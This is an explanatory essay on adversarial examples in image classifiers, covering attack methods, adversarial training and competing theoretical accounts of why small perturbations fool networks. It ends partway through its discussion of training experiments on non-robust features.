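# Adversarial examples: what they show about the representations neural networks learn, and why vulnerable models are deployed anyway

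## What adversarial examples are, and what a flawed representation would be

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately and slightly altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although the correct answer has not changed. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, changing each pixel by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. An image classifier then labelled the picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, though people see the same panda in both pictures.

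Adversarial examples exist for essentially every kind of neural network, and after more than a decade of work, no network resists them nearly as well as human vision does. This raises the scientific question of whether the errors show that networks learn flawed representations of the world, and the practical question of why organisations use networks they know are vulnerable.

### From pixels to a label

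A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers per image. A neural network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear rule, such as replacing negative results with zero. The results are called the layer's activations, and each is produced by a unit, or neuron. If φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ are the computations of the first, second and third layers, a three-layer network computes φ₃(φ₂(φ₁(x))) for an image x. The last layer produces one score per class, a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the most probable class becomes the label.

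A network's representation of an image at a given layer is the pattern of activations the image produces there. A feature is a property of the input that the network measures and uses, such as furriness. Researchers use the word "feature" in two ways. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, mean a function that takes an image and returns a number. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, mean a direction in the space of activations. The difference matters because a pattern can exist in the data even if no network has a direction for it.

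A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the correct label. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training sets the weights by repeatedly moving each one a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient can also be computed with respect to the image's pixels, with the weights held fixed. It then gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. An attacker who can compute this gradient knows whether to brighten or darken each pixel to raise the loss.

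### Attacks, budgets and two kinds of accuracy

An adversarial example for an image x with correct label c* is an image x + δ for which the network's most probable class is not c*, where the size of the change δ is at most ε, the perturbation budget. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses the most common setting for CIFAR-10, in which no colour value may change by more than 8/255 of its range, or about 3%. Other studies limit the Euclidean length of δ (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) or the number of altered pixels, so a budget means little unless the measure is also given.

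The budget is an imperfect substitute for the condition that matters, which is that the correct label stays the same. The formal definition in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) requires only a point within distance ε that the classifier assigns to another class. With a large enough ε, redrawing a 3 as a genuine 8 could satisfy this definition.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send queries to the model or guess at how it works. An adversarial example transfers when it succeeds against a model it was not made for, so an attacker can build one using white-box access to their own model and then try it on somebody else's. The taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, has separate headings for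 all three.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the worst change within the budget. Researchers can't test every possible change, so they run the strongest attacks they have and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, the result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack may make the model misclassify some of those images.

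The main way to raise robust accuracy is adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small on the training images x with labels y. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average loss small after an attacker has done the worst possible damage to each image:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner "max" represents the attacker, who picks the change δ within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer "min" represents the trainer, who adjusts the weights to lower that loss, and E is the average over training images. In practice, the trainer approximates the inner step by running an attack on each batch of images, then trains on the altered images.

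*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) gives typical figures for CIFAR-10. A normally trained network had a clean accuracy of 94.1% and a robust accuracy of 0.7% at a budget of 8/255. Adversarial training raised the robust accuracy of the same type of network to 61.6% but lowered its clean accuracy to 87.8%, and the network still misclassified more than a third of the images under attack.

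### The discovery in 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Shafahi and colleagues credit the first demonstrations to both that group and Battista Biggio's, which published attacks on classifiers the same year.

Szegedy's group worked with three kinds of network: small ones trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits; AlexNet, then the leading classifier of photographs, trained on the large ImageNet collection; and QuocNet, a very large network trained on unlabelled images. For a given image, they chose a wrong label and used an optimisation procedure to look for the smallest change that produced that label. The root-mean-square change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.06 for the digits and about 0.0065 for AlexNet. The AlexNet figure is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary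 image file, and people could not tell the altered photographs from the originals.

Random noise had a much weaker effect. When the group added so much noise to digits that people could hardly read them, a network still classified about half correctly. It got none of the adversarial digits made for it right, even though the changes to them were far smaller. The direction of a change therefore matters much more than its size, and a test set of ordinary noisy photographs would never have revealed the problem.

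The group then tested whether adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on different data. They split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks of the same design on each. Adversarial digits made for a network from one half caused an error rate of only 5.9% in a network from the other. When the researchers enlarged the same changes to 0.1 per pixel, the rate rose to 43%, while random noise of that size left it below 3%. Transfer was partial and needed larger changes, but networks trained on entirely different images shared some of their weak directions. This surprised researchers, who had expected each attack to work only on the model it was made for, according to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020), a philosopher's review of the debate.

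The same paper has a second, less cited finding that bears directly on representation. To learn what a unit responds to, researchers usually collect the images that activate it most and look for what they have in common. Szegedy's group did this for single units in late layers, and then for random directions, meaning random weighted mixtures of all the units in a layer. The images for random directions looked as coherent as those for single units. The group concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in single units. They judged coherence by eye, however, and later measurements count against the strong form of this claim. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites work in which single units matched meaningful concepts more closely than random directions did. The weaker claim that a network need not keep one concept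 in one unit still stands.

### From errors to missing concepts

A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that classifiers with excellent test results "are not learning the true underlying concepts" that determine the correct label. They compared such a classifier to a Potemkin village, a row of painted fronts that looks like a town only from the road. The argument runs roughly as follows.

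1. The classifier labels ordinary test images with high accuracy.
2. For almost any of these images there is a change, too small to affect what the image shows, after which the classifier gives a wrong label, often with high confidence.
3. A system that had learned the concept behind a label would not change its answer when nothing relevant to the concept had changed.
4. Therefore the classifier has not learned the concept. Its accuracy comes from something else, which coincides with the concept on ordinary images and parts from it elsewhere.

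The evidence that accurate classifiers fail on tiny changes is very strong. The claim about what having a concept requires is more open to dispute. People who know what a straight line is still misjudge straight lines in optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack the concept. One can reply that illusions are special constructions and that most drawings can't be turned into illusions by an invisible change, whereas nearly every photograph can be made adversarial by one. This is a reasonable reply, but it makes the inference a matter of degree. Low confidence in mistakes under attack doesn't show that a model has the concept either. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a shallow radial basis function network, a simple model that responds only to inputs close to a stored template. Its average confidence in its mistakes on attacked digits was just 1.2%, but it generalised poorly to new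 images.

A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the representation is wrong, since a network could encode an image well and misclassify it in the last step. Computer-vision researchers often use the distance between two images' activations to measure how different the images look to people. Goodfellow and colleagues argued separately that this measure is "clearly flawed" if two images that nobody can tell apart end up in different classes inside the network.

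Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, made 500,000 adversarial images from ImageNet photographs and recorded which ones activated each unit most. On real photographs, one unit in a network called VGG-16 appeared to detect the heads of birds. On adversarial images, it responded to many kinds of objects that the attack had made the network call birds, and it did not respond to real birds that the attack had made the network call something else. In the last convolutional layer, a late stage of the network, attacked images lay at 73% to 80% of the usual distance between their original class and the target class in three networks, so they had moved a good part of the way towards the wrong class.

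This places the damage before the final read-out, which strengthens the case that the representation is flawed. But it does not explain the damage, because the network computes its label from these late activations, so any attack that changes the label must also change them, whatever the cause.

Calling a representation flawed should require two things. First, a change that leaves the content of an image alone must move its activations to where another class belongs, and the results of Dong and colleagues suggest that this happens. Second, a better encoding must have been possible for the same task, because a limit that no system could escape is not a flaw in any one of them. Goodfellow and colleagues thought a better encoding was possible in theory, because by a known theorem a large enough network with a hidden layer can approximate any function, including one that resists small changes.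 Standard training does not require the network to learn such a function. Whether a network can learn one for real images, and by whose standard it would be better, depends on why adversarial examples exist.

### Four rival explanations

**Networks use real patterns that people ignore.** Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network picks up any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a person could see it. Ilyas and colleagues argue that photographs contain many patterns that are predictive but easy to reverse with a small change, which they call non-robust features. An attacker who reverses them changes the evidence the network relies on but not the evidence people rely on. This explains transfer, because different networks trained on similar data would find the same patterns. It also predicts that a network could learn to classify ordinary images from the attackers' perturbations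 alone.

On this view, the network has made no mistake about the task it was given. Ilyas and colleagues call the vulnerability a "human-centric phenomenon", and "misaligned with people" would describe the representation better than "flawed". But Buckner notes that a pattern can be predictive without being part of the scene. A lens flare, for example, shows where the sun was, but the camera produced it. If the patterns that networks use are similar artefacts of how networks process images, the representation is partly at fault. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge in a footnote that adversarial examples may also arise from other causes.

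Averaging twelve networks gave almost no protection against adversarial examples in a test by Goodfellow and colleagues, which is evidence against the idea that the errors are quirks of one trained model. The networks were trained on MNIST from different random starting weights. If random starting weights and a finite set of training images gave each network its own blind spots, attacks on one network should fail on the others, and averaging should cancel the errors. Instead, attacks aimed at the whole group produced an error rate of 91.1% in the group's joint answer, and attacks aimed at a single member still produced 87.9%.

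That result rules out quirks as the full explanation, at least at the large budget used there, but they still play a smaller role. Crawford and colleagues attacked one CIFAR-10 network and checked whether the altered images also affected four others that differed only in their random starting weights. At a budget of 3/255, about 40% of the successful attacks had almost no effect on the other four networks. At 8/255, the share was 0.2%. These cases are defects of a single trained network rather than flawed representations, because another training run of the same design would encode the same classes without that particular defect.

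**The fault lies in how features are packed into a layer.** A layer with a few hundred units may have to encode thousands of features. It can do so by giving them directions that are not perpendicular, which is called superposition, but then each feature slightly disturbs the readings of others. On ordinary images, few features are active at once and the disturbances stay small. An attacker can make many of these disturbances add up to one large false reading. The idea fits well with Szegedy's finding about random directions, since features that share directions would not each correspond to a single unit.

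Of the four explanations, this one fits the phrase "flawed representation" most literally, because the problem is in how the activations themselves are arranged. The arrangement may still be a reasonable tradeoff. A layer with more features than dimensions cannot make them all perpendicular, so avoiding overlap requires a wider layer or fewer features, and having fewer features may lower accuracy. The evidence for this explanation is also more recent than for the others. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) shows that superposition is enough to create vulnerability in small artificial networks, and presents this as an addition to the other explanations. Gorton and Lewis suggest that it may be the primary cause. But a survey by Arora et al. (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, cautions that a formula for how an attack could exploit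 the overlap does not establish that the overlap causes the vulnerability.

**Any classifier in many dimensions would have the problem.** If a region covers half of a sphere with thousands of dimensions, nearly every point outside the region is a short distance from it. A classifier with many classes gives most of them less than half of the space, so nearly every point in those classes is close to the border, whatever the border's shape. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) observes that almost any classifier with more than two classes meets this half-space condition.

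If this argument held for real photographs, no encoding could do better, and it would be wrong to call the representation flawed. But the theorems also assume that the images of a class spread widely through the space, and natural images may well be packed into a tiny part of it. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that wherever a robust classifier exists, the data must concentrate in regions of small volume. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated the relevant property on actual datasets and concluded that it cannot be the sole reason existing classifiers fail. Even Shafahi and colleagues, who proved some of the best-known theorems of this kind, attribute the vulnerability more to the distribution of the data than to the number of dimensions. Human vision is also a difficulty for the strong version of the argument, because people look at the same images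 and are mostly unaffected by the changes that defeat networks.

More than one of these explanations can be true, and the same observation can often support two of them. If a network does learn to classify real images from perturbations alone, Ilyas and colleagues count that as proof that the perturbations contain real patterns in the data. Gorton and Lewis accept the experiment but suggest that the perturbations carry jumbled combinations of useful features that interfere with one another inside the network. To distinguish between the two interpretations, an experimenter would have to vary either the data or how tightly the network packs its features, while holding the other constant.

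## Mathematical arguments about why small changes suffice

Nobody has an exact description of how natural photographs are distributed, so researchers prove theorems about simplified data. Some of these theorems apply to every possible classifier, which would mean that no encoding could do better. Others show that a robust solution exists but training doesn't find it. They reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions, so each theorem is relevant only to the extent that natural images meet its assumptions.

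### Many small changes that add up

The simplest argument concerns a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. An attacker who can change each number by at most ε does the most damage by moving every number by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. If there are n inputs and the weights have an average magnitude of m, this moves the score by ε × m × n.

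A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. If the attacker can change each by 8/255, or about 0.031, and the average weight size is 0.01, the chosen change moves the score by 0.031 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. With random signs, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by only 0.031 × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017. The chosen change is about 55 times as effective, although every pixel changes by the same amount in both cases. This is why random noise had so little effect in the experiments of Szegedy's group.

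Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave almost linearly over short distances, because designers choose nearly linear components that are easy to train. If so, a single gradient should be enough to plan an attack. Their fast gradient sign method uses the change

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where J is the loss for an image x with label y and weights θ. The attacker computes the gradient only once and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. For a linear classifier with two classes, no other change within the budget does more damage. For a deep network the method is only an approximation.

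The gradient-sign method worked well on both linear and nonlinear models. Changing each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range, which still leaves digits readable, raised the error rate of a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A nonlinear network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training such a network on digits with random noise of the same size barely helped, since random noise rarely shifts an image in a direction that causes errors. Training it on gradient-sign examples cut the error rate on such examples to 17.9%.

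These results support the claim that networks are close to linear over short distances, but they don't establish that linearity causes their vulnerability. *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* (2018) objects that a shift in the score matters only relative to the image's distance from the decision boundary. A shift of 0.96 changes the label of an image with a score of 0.5 but not of an image with a score of 10. Larger images may also start with larger scores, since more pixels contribute to the score, so adding pixels doesn't necessarily make a classifier more fragile.

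The linearity argument therefore assumes that typical scores are small compared with ε × m × n. The classifier of 3s and 7s met this condition, at least for perturbations that large. If the argument is right, the vulnerability comes from the function the network has learned, and a less linear network could be less vulnerable, though it might be harder to train. The argument doesn't explain why training would put weight on thousands of inputs that hardly matter individually.

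### When accuracy depends on fragile features

Small changes may suffice because many weak clues can add up to very strong evidence. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows this with an artificial task. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. The other d features are weak, and each is drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of η times the label.

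With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the sign of a single feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 still has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label, but its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time.

An attacker can now shift each weak feature by 0.06 against the label. The shift is tiny compared with the feature's natural variation, but it moves the mean from 0.03 to −0.03, so the weak features' average has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign.

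Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ against such shifts. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy. The bound comes from inputs whose strong feature points to one class while their weak features point to the other. In ordinary data this happens when the strong feature is wrong, which is 5% of the time, but under attack it happens when the strong feature is right, which is 95% of the time. The classifier cannot distinguish the two cases. To be very accurate on ordinary data it has to follow the weak features, which makes it wrong on most attacked inputs. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without an attack.

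In this construction, the fragility comes from the data. Even with unlimited examples and perfect training, a classifier trained only for accuracy on clean inputs would be fragile. Attacks would also transfer between models, as in the account of Ilyas and colleagues.

Natural images only partly fit the assumptions. The argument assumes that the weak features are independent, but neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so averaging them removes less noise. Still, Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern in linear classifiers trained on MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label. When they restricted ordinary training to the more informative pixels, the classifier became robust, and adding the other pixels back made it more accurate but less robust.

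This theorem is compatible with robust human vision, because people could resemble the classifier that uses only the strong feature. Tsipras and colleagues note that models outperform people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using brittle features that people ignore. The theorem may help explain why adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs. It does not explain why adversarially trained networks remain so much less robust than people, because adversarial training finds the robust classifier in the artificial task.

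### Distance in many dimensions

Another group of theorems relies only on how volume behaves in many dimensions and doesn't need strong or weak features. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. They trained a network on 50 million points to tell which sphere a point was on, and it made no errors on 20 million test points. Yet when they searched along the inner sphere from random starting points, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

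The explanation is that on a sphere with n dimensions, any one coordinate of a random point is typically only about 1/√n. Whichever direction one calls "up", nearly all points lie close to the equator. To keep errors as far as possible from other points, one would pack them into a cap around a pole. But in 500 dimensions, a cap that holds just 1% of the sphere already reaches down to a height of about 0.10. Gilmer and colleagues proved that for a classifier with accuracy p, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of

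Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. The formula gives about 0.10 for an accuracy of 99%, and still only 0.21 for one error in a million. They trained 60 networks of three designs, and all had distances close to this limit.

The theorem does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and such classifiers exist for this task. One measures a point's distance from the centre and sets the boundary at 1.15. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs another robust classifier from the distances between data points. Gilmer and colleagues also started a simple network at a perfect solution and kept training it. The average loss fell, but errors appeared within 1,000 steps. The errors therefore come from training, and geometry explains why they are close to other points even when they are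 rare.

The proof assumes that the data are spread evenly over a sphere, which is not true of handwritten digits. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of MNIST digits and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. An ordinary network with a similar error rate, 0.7%, had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so the geometry of the digits would allow errors about five times as far away. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also concludes that the sphere result alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples.

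Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar result for images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, which form a cube with one dimension per value. They considered a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. Let U be the highest density of the class's images anywhere in the cube, compared with images spread evenly over it. A random image from the class is either misclassified already or within Euclidean distance ε of a different label, with a probability of at least

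1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

If the images are spread evenly, U is 1, and a change of length 1 is enough for 99.97% of them. The cube for CIFAR-10 measures 55 from corner to corner, so a change of length 1 is small.

Natural images, however, are far from evenly spread. A change of 8/255 to all 3,072 numbers has a length of 1.74, and at that length the formula gives no guarantee once U exceeds about two billion. In 3,072 dimensions, a class exceeds that limit if its images avoid just 0.7% of the range of each colour value. Real classes are far more concentrated. Salvatore and colleagues estimated that the natural images in a CIFAR-10 class vary along only about 20 dimensions. Such a class may still be vulnerable, but the theorem cannot show that it is. The formula also gives no guarantee, even for evenly spread images, when the budget is 8/255 per pixel rather than a total length.

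Shafahi and colleagues then separated the effect of dimension from the effect of the data. They enlarged MNIST digits by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels, and proved that this leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged if the perturbation budget grows in proportion to the length of the image. Ordinary networks still became more vulnerable on the enlarged digits, which the group attributed to weak training. They also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixel values with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more vulnerable, even after adversarial training, and the group suggested that this was largely because photographs are more complex.

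*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) instead assumes that images come from a generator that draws d hidden numbers at random from a normal distribution and turns them smoothly into an image, as some image-generating networks do. Suppose that changing the hidden numbers by some distance changes the image by at most L times that distance, and that no class covers more than half of the images. Then, for any classifier, changing an image by a distance of 2L is enough to alter the label for more than 80% of images. After suitable scaling, the images have a length of about √d. If L is 1, the change is therefore about 20% of the image's length for 100 hidden numbers, but only about 2% for 10,000.

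Fawzi and colleagues applied this argument to CIFAR-10, using a generator with 100 hidden numbers. They calculated that a change of at most 10% of the image's length would fool any classifier on a quarter of the images. Two normally trained networks failed at the same rate with changes of about 0.02%, and an adversarially trained one with changes of 0.2%. Fawzi and colleagues think the true limit may be lower than 10%. But if it is close to 10%, most of the vulnerability comes from the networks rather than from the data and their geometry.

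### Whether the theorems would apply to people

A theorem about every classifier also covers human vision. If its assumptions held for photographs and the sizes of change usually studied, almost every picture of a cat could be altered imperceptibly so that people saw something else. Nobody has found such pictures. Fawzi and colleagues concluded that if people resist small changes, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with very many latent variables.

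Gilmer's theorem applies only to classifiers that make errors, but people make errors too. If photographs were spread evenly over a sphere with 3,072 dimensions and a person mislabelled 5% of them, then by the formula above the average photograph would be only about 3% of its length away from one that the person gets wrong. The apparent stability of human vision is therefore also evidence against the assumption that photographs are spread evenly.

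This evidence is limited because nobody can compute gradients through a person's visual system, so the search for changes that fool people has been much less thorough than the search for changes that fool networks. A nearby error may exist even if nobody can find it, and Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, treats whether errors exist and whether they can be reached as separate problems. Human vision therefore makes it unlikely, but not impossible, that adversarial examples are inevitable when changes are limited to ones too small to see.

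No classifier can be robust to changes of every size, because a big enough change turns one object into another. Every task therefore has a limit, but that limit depends on the data, the strength of the attacker and how one measures a change. For this reason, Shafahi and colleagues call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed".

### Too little data or too small a network

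Even where a robust classifier exists, there may not be enough data to learn it. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes that form round, normally distributed clouds in d dimensions, centred at opposite points. They set the spread of the clouds so that one labelled example is usually enough to learn a classifier with 99% accuracy. Learning one that also resists a small change of fixed size to every coordinate requires a number of examples that grows roughly with √d, whatever the learning algorithm.

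When two classes form round clouds of points, a classifier needs more training examples to resist small changes than to classify ordinary inputs, because one example gives only a noisy estimate of where a class's centre is. On ordinary inputs, the errors in that estimate mostly cancel out when the classifier sums over thousands of coordinates. An attacker can align the change with the errors so that they add up, and only more examples can make the errors smaller. The number of examples needed grows roughly with √d, where d is the number of coordinates, and √d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. This figure doesn't estimate how many more photographs a network needs, because the proof leaves constant factors open and photographs do not form two round clouds.

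The gap also depends on the type of data. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second task in which every coordinate is either +1 or −1. A classifier can remove any small change by rounding each coordinate to the nearer value, so robustness needs hardly any extra data. MNIST digits are nearly all black or white, and adding a rounding step to a network made it almost as robust as the best known methods at a budget of 0.1. Colour photographs use the whole range of brightness, so rounding does not work for them.

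On CIFAR-10, the group's adversarially trained network resisted attacks on nearly all its training images but on only 47% of new ones, though it classified about 87% of new images correctly when they were not attacked. One would expect this pattern if the network had too little training data. On this account, the learned representation is imperfect but would improve with more examples, which is compatible with human vision being robust.

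The size of the network may be a further constraint. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered networks that fit their training data very closely. They measured fragility by the Lipschitz constant, which is the fastest rate at which the output can change as the input changes. For n training examples with d dimensions and a network with p adjustable parameters, they proved that this constant is at least of the order of

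√(nd / p)

when other factors are held fixed. A network with about n parameters can fit the data, but its Lipschitz constant is then at least about √d. To fit the data smoothly, it needs about nd parameters, or d times as many.

The proof uses a counting argument. When the data has many dimensions d, a function that changes slowly has almost the same value at nearly all data points, so it is extremely unlikely to match n noisy labels. For any one function with Lipschitz constant L, the probability is roughly exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions. If p is much smaller than nd/L², probably none with Lipschitz constant L fits the labels.

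This argument requires the data to come from a distribution with the concentration property just described, called isoperimetry, or from a mixture of several such distributions. It also requires noisy labels, a network that fits part of the noise, and weights that are not extremely large. Nobody knows whether natural images have the concentration property. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a version of the law without it, but the minimum is then only on the order of √(n/p), which no longer implies that a smooth fit needs d times as many parameters. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) extends the law to a broad family of single-peaked distributions.

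Bubeck and Sellke made a rough estimate for ImageNet, which they described as highly speculative. With 14 million images and an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values, a robust network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robustly trained ImageNet networks at the time had 100 million to 1 billion, so they may have been too small. But the result depends heavily on the effective dimension. They also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet, which would lower the requirement to roughly 560 million parameters, a size such networks had already reached. The law gives only a minimum size, and a network that meets it can still be fragile.

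### How training can miss a robust solution

Even with enough data and a large enough network, training still has to find the robust solution. It starts from random weights, and *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) proves that various convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, have adversarial examples before any training. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes a related proof by Wang and colleagues that networks remain vulnerable when trained in the "lazy regime", where the weights barely move from their random starting values. Training may therefore have to remove some fragility that is present from the start. Both results cover only networks at or near their starting weights, so they don't establish how far training can do this.

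Training can also approach a robust solution very slowly. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) proved this in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* for a network of two neurons trained on two points, at −1 and +1, by gradient descent, the step-by-step method of reducing the loss. The most robust boundary lies halfway between the points, at 0. The trained boundary converges to 0, but its distance from 0 after t steps shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t). Halving the distance thus means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million, and halving it again takes a trillion steps.

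They argue that large networks are unlikely to converge faster, but their proof doesn't cover large networks, and training methods other than plain gradient descent may behave differently. A boundary slightly off centre still leaves a wide margin on both sides. The result shows that longer training is a poor way to reach the best possible margin, but it doesn't show that the margin is tiny.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, give a more direct reason why training would produce a fragile representation. In their task, the data form k clusters in d dimensions, with about half of the clusters in each of two classes. A class "animal", for example, might have separate clusters for cats, birds and frogs. The cluster centres are mutually perpendicular vectors of length √d. A robust network exists for this task, with one neuron per cluster, and it tolerates changes of length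 on the order of √d.

Li and colleagues proved that gradient descent, starting from small random weights, leads a two-layer network to a different solution, in which each neuron's weights are an average of the cluster centres in a class. An input from any cluster in the class activates this average, so the network classifies ordinary inputs almost perfectly. But an attacker can now subtract a little of every centre in the class instead of removing the one feature that is present, because the neuron adds up all these small changes. The required length of the perturbation falls from the order of √d to the order of √(d/k). With d = 10,000 dimensions and k = 100 clusters, that is about 10 instead of 100, ignoring constant factors.

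Of the theorems discussed here, this one is the strongest argument that networks learn flawed representations. The data allow a robust solution that a network of the same type can represent and that is just as accurate on ordinary inputs, so the vulnerability comes from the encoding that training produces. Vardi, Frei and their colleagues had already shown that training can miss robust solutions on similar data, and Li and colleagues identified the averaging as the mechanism.

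They also proved that more detailed labels solve the problem in this setting. A network that learns to tell all k clusters apart, and whose answers are then merged into the two classes, again tolerates changes of order √d. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they observed similar averaging and found that finer labels made networks more robust. Real classes do contain subtypes, but the proof requires the clusters' centres to be perpendicular, and those of cats and dogs are not, because the animals share features such as fur and legs. The proof also covers only two-layer networks, and it is still a conjecture that deep networks average features in the same way.

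## Training experiments on what the perturbations contain

Ilyas and colleagues used training experiments to test whether real photographs contain predictive patterns that a small change reverses, a question that theorems about simplified data can't settle. They built altered training sets in which only some kinds of pattern predicted the label, trained ordinary networks on them, and measured how well those networks classified normal photographs.

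### Useful features and robust features

The definitions are for a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is a function f of the image x, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. It is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has made the worst change δ within the budget to every image:

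E[ min_δ y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature clearly meets the first condition but fails the second even with γ = 0, so an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average.

The artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues has a feature of each kind. The strong feature matches the label 95% of the time, so its correlation with the label is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and a shift of 0.06 lowers this only to 0.84. The rescaled average of the 10,000 weak features has a correlation of about 0.95, but the same shift changes it to −0.95.

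The formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature is too broad. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one can produce a feature that meets the definition, even though its predictive part is robust. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) calls the definition vacuous because every dataset has non-robust features under it. One can change any robust feature's values only on inputs slightly different from the real images, so that it works as before on the data but fails under attack. The definition alone therefore can't show that photographs contain fragile predictive features, and that claim depends on the experiments.

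### Learning from images with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues built their best-known training sets as follows.

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, they picked a target class.
3. They changed the image, by a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, so that the network assigned it to the target class. Spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values, this is a little over 2/255 per value.
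4. They stored the altered image with the target class as its label.
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

One version used randomly chosen target classes. A picture of a dog might be labeled "ship", and nearly all the labels look wrong to a person. The new network still classified 63.3% of the clean test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training. The same experiment on a nine-class version of ImageNet gave 87.9%.

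This is possible because the images labelled "ship" share something that also occurs in photos of real ships. Each contains a perturbation that made the first network classify it as a ship. The visible objects can't explain the result, since every label has about the same mixture of dogs, trucks and birds. If the perturbations exploited only a blind spot of the first network, the new network would have learned to detect something that photos of real ships don't contain, and would have done no better than guessing.

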